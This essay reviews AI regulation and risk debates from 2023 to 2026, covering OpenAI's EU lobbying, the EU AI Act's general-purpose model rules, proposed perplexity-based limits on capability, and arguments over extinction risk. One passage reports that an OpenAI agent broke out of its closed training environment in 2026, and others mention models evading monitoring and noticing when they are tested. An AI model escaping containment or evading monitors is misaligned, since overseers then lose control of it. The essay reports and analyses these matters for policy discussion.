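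Two days before the roundup, TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws mainly on a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it added that people could use the model for high-risk purposes.

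OpenAI, like Microsoft and Google, wanted the heavy duties to fall on companies that used a general-purpose model for something risky. It objected to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its output could pass for human work, because that would have covered nearly everything OpenAI sold. It also wanted to make safety updates to a model without waiting for a new assessment, and it asked for exceptions in education and employment for tasks like drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check.

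The text that Parliament adopted no longer contained the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The documents show that OpenAI made requests and that legislators later made several of the changes it wanted. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI caused those changes, because larger companies were lobbying for the same outcome. Parliament also replaced the high-risk label with the new duties for foundation models, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported creating the foundation model category.

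The story embarrassed OpenAI because Altman had spent the previous month calling for oversight of powerful models. Mowshowitz did not think OpenAI was being hypocritical. He wrote that some regulations are good and others are bad, and that a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its business while sincerely wanting a different rule for a different danger. He readily agreed that OpenAI had written the white paper to protect its competitive position.

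That answers the simplest version of the charge, but Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made a more specific one. He said OpenAI had described its safety measures to officials at length but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. Mowshowitz did not address this, though he pointed out that there was no evidence of OpenAI lobbying to make any part of the law stricter. A Commission source gave Perrigo a similar account of a meeting in June 2022, at which OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". TIME had only the documents the Commission released, so OpenAI may have asked for stricter rules elsewhere, although its spokesperson had an obvious opportunity to mention it if so.

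### Did the draft leave training unchecked?

Mowshowitz also quoted the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who objected that the Act exempted all AI research and development. Davidad considered limits on the largest training runs (the computations that produce models) and inspections of those runs the main way for regulators to deal with superintelligence, and he wrote that both were "completely absent". Rules that applied only from release would come too late for a model that was dangerous before then.

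The adopted text largely supports him. Article 2(5d) would exempt research, testing and development from the Act before a system reached the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. But Parliament let the Commission issue further rules to prevent abuse of the exemption.

But Davidad's account leaves out two provisions. A provider that wanted to release a foundation model would have had to show that it had looked for risks and reduced them throughout development, including training. A new AI Office would also have defined "large training run", recorded and monitored the runs it knew about, and reported on them every year. That clause, as published on EUR-Lex, would not have let the office stop a run or enter a data center, and a company that never released its model would have faced few constraints.

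The negotiators later went further. In November 2023, Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed that the Commission alone supervise foundation models and have "high-impact" ones tested by people trying to break them, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The final Act renamed foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and split them into two groups. Every provider has four broad duties, including technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, try to break it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and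 protect it from theft. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that threshold.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | Every foundation model provider | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Summary of all content, for every model |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Lighter documentation duties, unless systemic-risk |
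| Large training runs | AI Office records those it knows of | Provider must notify the Commission |
| AI Office | Independent body | Part of the Commission |
| Highest fine for model providers | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The notification rule comes closest to answering Davidad. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which are very different from the harms listed in the 2021 proposal. Still, the final Act keeps the research exemption and applies it to models as well as systems, and nobody needs the Commission's permission to start a training run of any size.

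### The Act in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans applied only from 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

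The EU has delayed the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) records. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

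Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The package also added a ban, in effect since this month, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a way software can detect. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

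The amendments did not change the core duties for general-purpose models, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement. Parliament added the rules for general-purpose models late, and the Commission had barely considered such models in 2021, yet these rules are already enforceable. The high-risk rules at the center of the original proposal will start to apply more than six years after the Commission published it.

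## What did the labs and their critics argue about the danger?

OpenAI had lobbied for lighter obligations in the EU, but Altman also wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models, including OpenAI's. He explained how they should do this in an early May 2023 interview with TIME's former editor-in-chief, which Mowshowitz discussed in his roundup.

### When to slow down

In *Read TIME’s Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman told Felsenthal that the rules should cover models above a threshold of power. Developers would have to report these models to the government, allow outside audits and pass safety evaluations. He thought it best to define the threshold by what a model can do. He said the computing power used to train it would be the easiest measure, but an imperfect one. The EU later used computing power. In the long run, he wanted something like the International Atomic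 Energy Agency for very powerful training hardware. He also advised people to be skeptical of any company that calls for its own regulation.

Altman rejected the popular comparison between AI and social media. He said AI was closer to nuclear material or an engineered pathogen, which one person could use to do enormous damage, whereas one person alone on a social network can do little. He was confident that people could manage the danger if they were extremely vigilant and talked frankly about how badly things could go. Mowshowitz called this the correct optimistic view, though he expected the problem to be harder than Altman did. He thought the proposed rules were the right core approach.

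Felsenthal then asked how Altman would know when to slow down. Altman gave three conditions: models improving "in ways that we don't fully understand", significant disruption to society, and too little progress on alignment given the abilities expected from the next training run.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, complained on Twitter that Altman's three conditions were completely vague, and asked, "Do we not already have 3/3?" Another critic, Daniel Eth, wondered whether the first condition meant abilities growing much faster than the scale of the models would predict. If so, he wrote, Altman should say that.

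Mowshowitz didn't think it was quite that stark. He agreed that the first condition was already met, since models were plainly improving in ways nobody fully understood. The second was not met, but he objected to waiting for it. He thought the test should be whether the next model is about to cause disruption, and he could not imagine a real GPT-5 that wouldn't. His answer on the third depended on what "alignment" meant. He thought OpenAI was on track to stop GPT-5 from saying racist things, but not to stop a model from killing everyone if it would otherwise do so, and he saw this as the actual reason to slow down. He wanted someone to put all three conditions into objective technical language, and thought there was a good chance they would then be useful.

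Taken literally, the first condition would have required OpenAI to stop years earlier, because nobody has ever fully understood how large language models improve. The third is the most useful, since it depends on how the danger compares with the means of controlling it. But applying it requires a forecast of the next model's capabilities and a measure of progress on alignment, and Altman offered neither in 2023.

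### The limits OpenAI proposed in 2026

Altman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to pass each limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. This is close to Altman's third condition from 2023, but as a rule for the whole industry.

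For the measurement, they suggested perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, researchers take text from outside its training data, find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

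Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that nearly all of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 and adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Under the proposal, companies would therefore commit to stopping at a limit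 until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Davidmanheim objected that the score depends on how a company divides text into tokens, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one eighth. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

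Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more basic objection, that loss covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan's article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool. The table gives some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article.

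| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and scored worse than o1 and o3. According to oaoage, Kaplan's other two objections are that companies can change the loss figure by changing how they set up training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

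Mowshowitz (2026) had already written in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity misses "at least half the picture". He noticed that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the reasoning models that accounted for most of the progress in those years. He still found the measure useful, especially for tracking one company's models over time. He called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and Kaplan did so four days later.

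The two companies are closer than they sound in this exchange, because Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But neither proposal is binding yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

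That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it has already stopped once. Constantin reports that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" and argues from this for shared rules. An escape is a much cruder signal than the one Mowshowitz asked for in 2023. His request is about half met, because there is now a disputed numerical measure of capability but still no agreed test of whether people can control what they are building.

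### Is the fear of extinction unscientific?

Some critics saw no reason to slow down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of extinction unscientific in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published earlier in June 2023. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

These are reasonable questions to put to people who want to restrict a very useful technology. If a misbehaving chatbot is evidence of danger, and a well-behaved one shows only that the danger hasn't arrived yet, then nothing can count against the fear. Restrictions based on that fear would have no natural end, and nobody could use the warning to decide when to act.

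Mowshowitz had decided that Andreessen's essay was too weak to deserve a point-by-point answer. He changed his mind when Antonio García Martínez, a writer and podcast host, asked whether anyone had seriously rebutted it. García Martínez wanted to know what criterion Mowshowitz would accept for rejecting extinction as too improbable, "because we can sit here imagining sci-fi scenarios forever". Mowshowitz called this the best objection in the essay and answered with a long list, partly borrowed from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher.

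Their first reply was that the demand would rule out almost all important decisions, because people make them without a decisive test. Krueger's examples were military and economic policy, where experiments are mostly impossible and governments rely on theory, history and judgment. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop the subject because it isn't science, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. Economists often disagree for decades, and a government that acts on the wrong theory can do a lot of harm.

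Mowshowitz also turned the demand around and asked what experiment would falsify the claim that AI is safe. He thought Andreessen was treating extinction as a strange outcome that needs one specific mechanism, so that anyone who ruled out the mechanism could stop worrying. His question shows that neither side can claim to win by default. García Martínez could answer that people have predicted many catastrophes that never came, which is some reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but that argument is about probabilities rather than what counts as science.

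The most obvious experiment would be to build a system much more capable than people and see what happens. Mowshowitz objected that if the fear is correct, this experiment kills everyone. He is right that nobody should wait for it, but a good theory of the danger should still predict something about weaker systems. He said that it does, because alignment researchers constantly make and test specific claims about existing models. Those results are real science, but someone still has to argue that they will hold for far more capable systems.

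Davidad, who had criticized the EU's draft, distinguished two meanings of "unscientific." He thought someone who starts out skeptical could quite reasonably say that the evidence for extinction risk doesn't meet scientific standards, and so decline to defer to the eminent scientists who believe in it. But he said this only justifies withholding belief and doesn't show that the scientists are wrong. The philosopher Seth Lazar suspected a straw man, since critics may only mean that the argument falls short of the standards that give people confidence in science. Davidad replied that he meant the same thing, and was only pointing out what doesn't follow from it.

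His distinction is the best answer in the exchange and is fair to both sides. Andreessen needed the stronger conclusion because he was telling people they could safely go ahead. Still, none of these replies answers his question about how anyone would know the danger was close. Leahy and Mowshowitz had asked Altman the same thing.

Mowshowitz said his p(doom) would fall substantially if he saw progress in controlling current systems, especially on the first attempt, progress in understanding how existing models work inside, or an example of something clearly dumber successfully aligning something clearly smarter without outside help. He admitted that none of these was a great test. He also gave no thresholds for them, the same weakness he had found in Altman's list.

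He could not think of any single safe and plausible experiment that would bring his p(doom) below 1 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent would have to move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 99 to reach 1 percent. That would take a result about 25 times as likely in a world where AI turns out to be safe as in one where it doesn't.

### The six-month test

One of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had such a test. If humanity was still alive six months after AI became able to write non-trivial math and physics papers, he would put p(doom) below 1 percent and conclude that something was deeply wrong with his worldview.

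He reasoned that an AI this capable could do 50 years of theoretical research in months, including research on AI safety, so either everyone would die quickly or the safety problem would be solved. The AI wouldn't need to be brilliant, he argued, because research would speed up by a factor of 200 if it could produce a mediocre but correct paper for $50 instead of the $10,000 it costs in graduate student salaries.

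Other readers replied that surviving six months would rule out only the fastest catastrophes, and the arithmetic supports them. If someone starts with a 20 percent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, survival lowers it below 1 percent only if about 96 percent of the fatal scenarios would have happened within the six months. If half of them take longer, the estimate falls only to about 11 percent.

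They also described several ways in which AI could write papers without killing anyone or solving the safety problem. It might be too slow to matter, or produce average work when most progress comes from the best 1 percent of scientists. Good papers might become 100 times easier to write while bad ones became a million times easier, in which case useful safety ideas would be lost among the bad papers. Or AI might write a complete and correct book on safety that companies ignored. The first reader answered that companies would use the book if its methods also made models better at following instructions. His critic told him not to underestimate incompetence, giving the example of a programmer who pastes in the alignment code but forgets to run it.

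Another reader cited a tweet, apparently about an AI-written paper, and asked whether he now expected to die within six months. He replied that the paper was not in mathematics or physics, and that the AI had relied on a ready-made database, which was more help than he had in mind. After the complaint that "non-trivial" was too vague, he said he meant papers that build on one another coherently.

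Even so, it is hard to say when the six months began. If they started with the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, they end on 6 April 2027. Someone who accepts more modest results could start the count earlier and might say the test is already over, while someone who also requires results in physics could start it later. Survival until April would be good news, but it would be little evidence about the slower dangers the other readers had in mind.

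### Experts and the Munk Debate

Many prominent people had signed the May statement on extinction risk from AI. Deborah Raji, who studies bias and accountability in AI, complained that its supporters expected people to believe them on authority alone. She said it had taken many years of research to convince people that machine learning models might be biased, and that some still denied it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered that for more than a decade people had told him nobody serious believed in catastrophic risks from AGI, so it was fair to point out that this was untrue. Raji replied that the "supposed acceptance" of chief executives and researchers could not justify the policies people were asking for. Legg asked why she wrote "supposed" and whether she thought the signatories hadn't meant what they signed.

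Legg had the stronger case on that last point, since the statement was a single plain sentence. But a list of signatures can only refute the claim that no expert is worried. Raji was right that it can't show how large the danger is or justify a particular law. In a complaint that Mowshowitz quoted with approval, Alex Lawsen wrote that skeptics had first dismissed the worriers for lacking credentials, then accused them of appealing to authority once people with credentials joined in. Yet Lawsen agreed that pointing at experts is not a good argument, and Mowshowitz wanted everyone to look at the arguments themselves.

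About 3,000 people attended a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian public debate series, in Toronto on 22 June, the day the roundup appeared. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

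Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines could well become more capable than people, that nobody knew how to control such machines, and that even controllable ones could be catastrophic if malicious people used them. LeCun saw safety as an engineering problem that people would solve gradually, as they had with jet engines, by designing AI systems whose objectives keep them within limits. Mitchell considered the catastrophe scenarios speculative and a distraction from harms AI was already causing. She also doubted that a machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to understand what people wanted. This last argument doesn't address the main worry, because a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

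Audience support for the motion fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent afterward, while opposition rose from 33 to 36 percent. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although almost two-thirds of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat.
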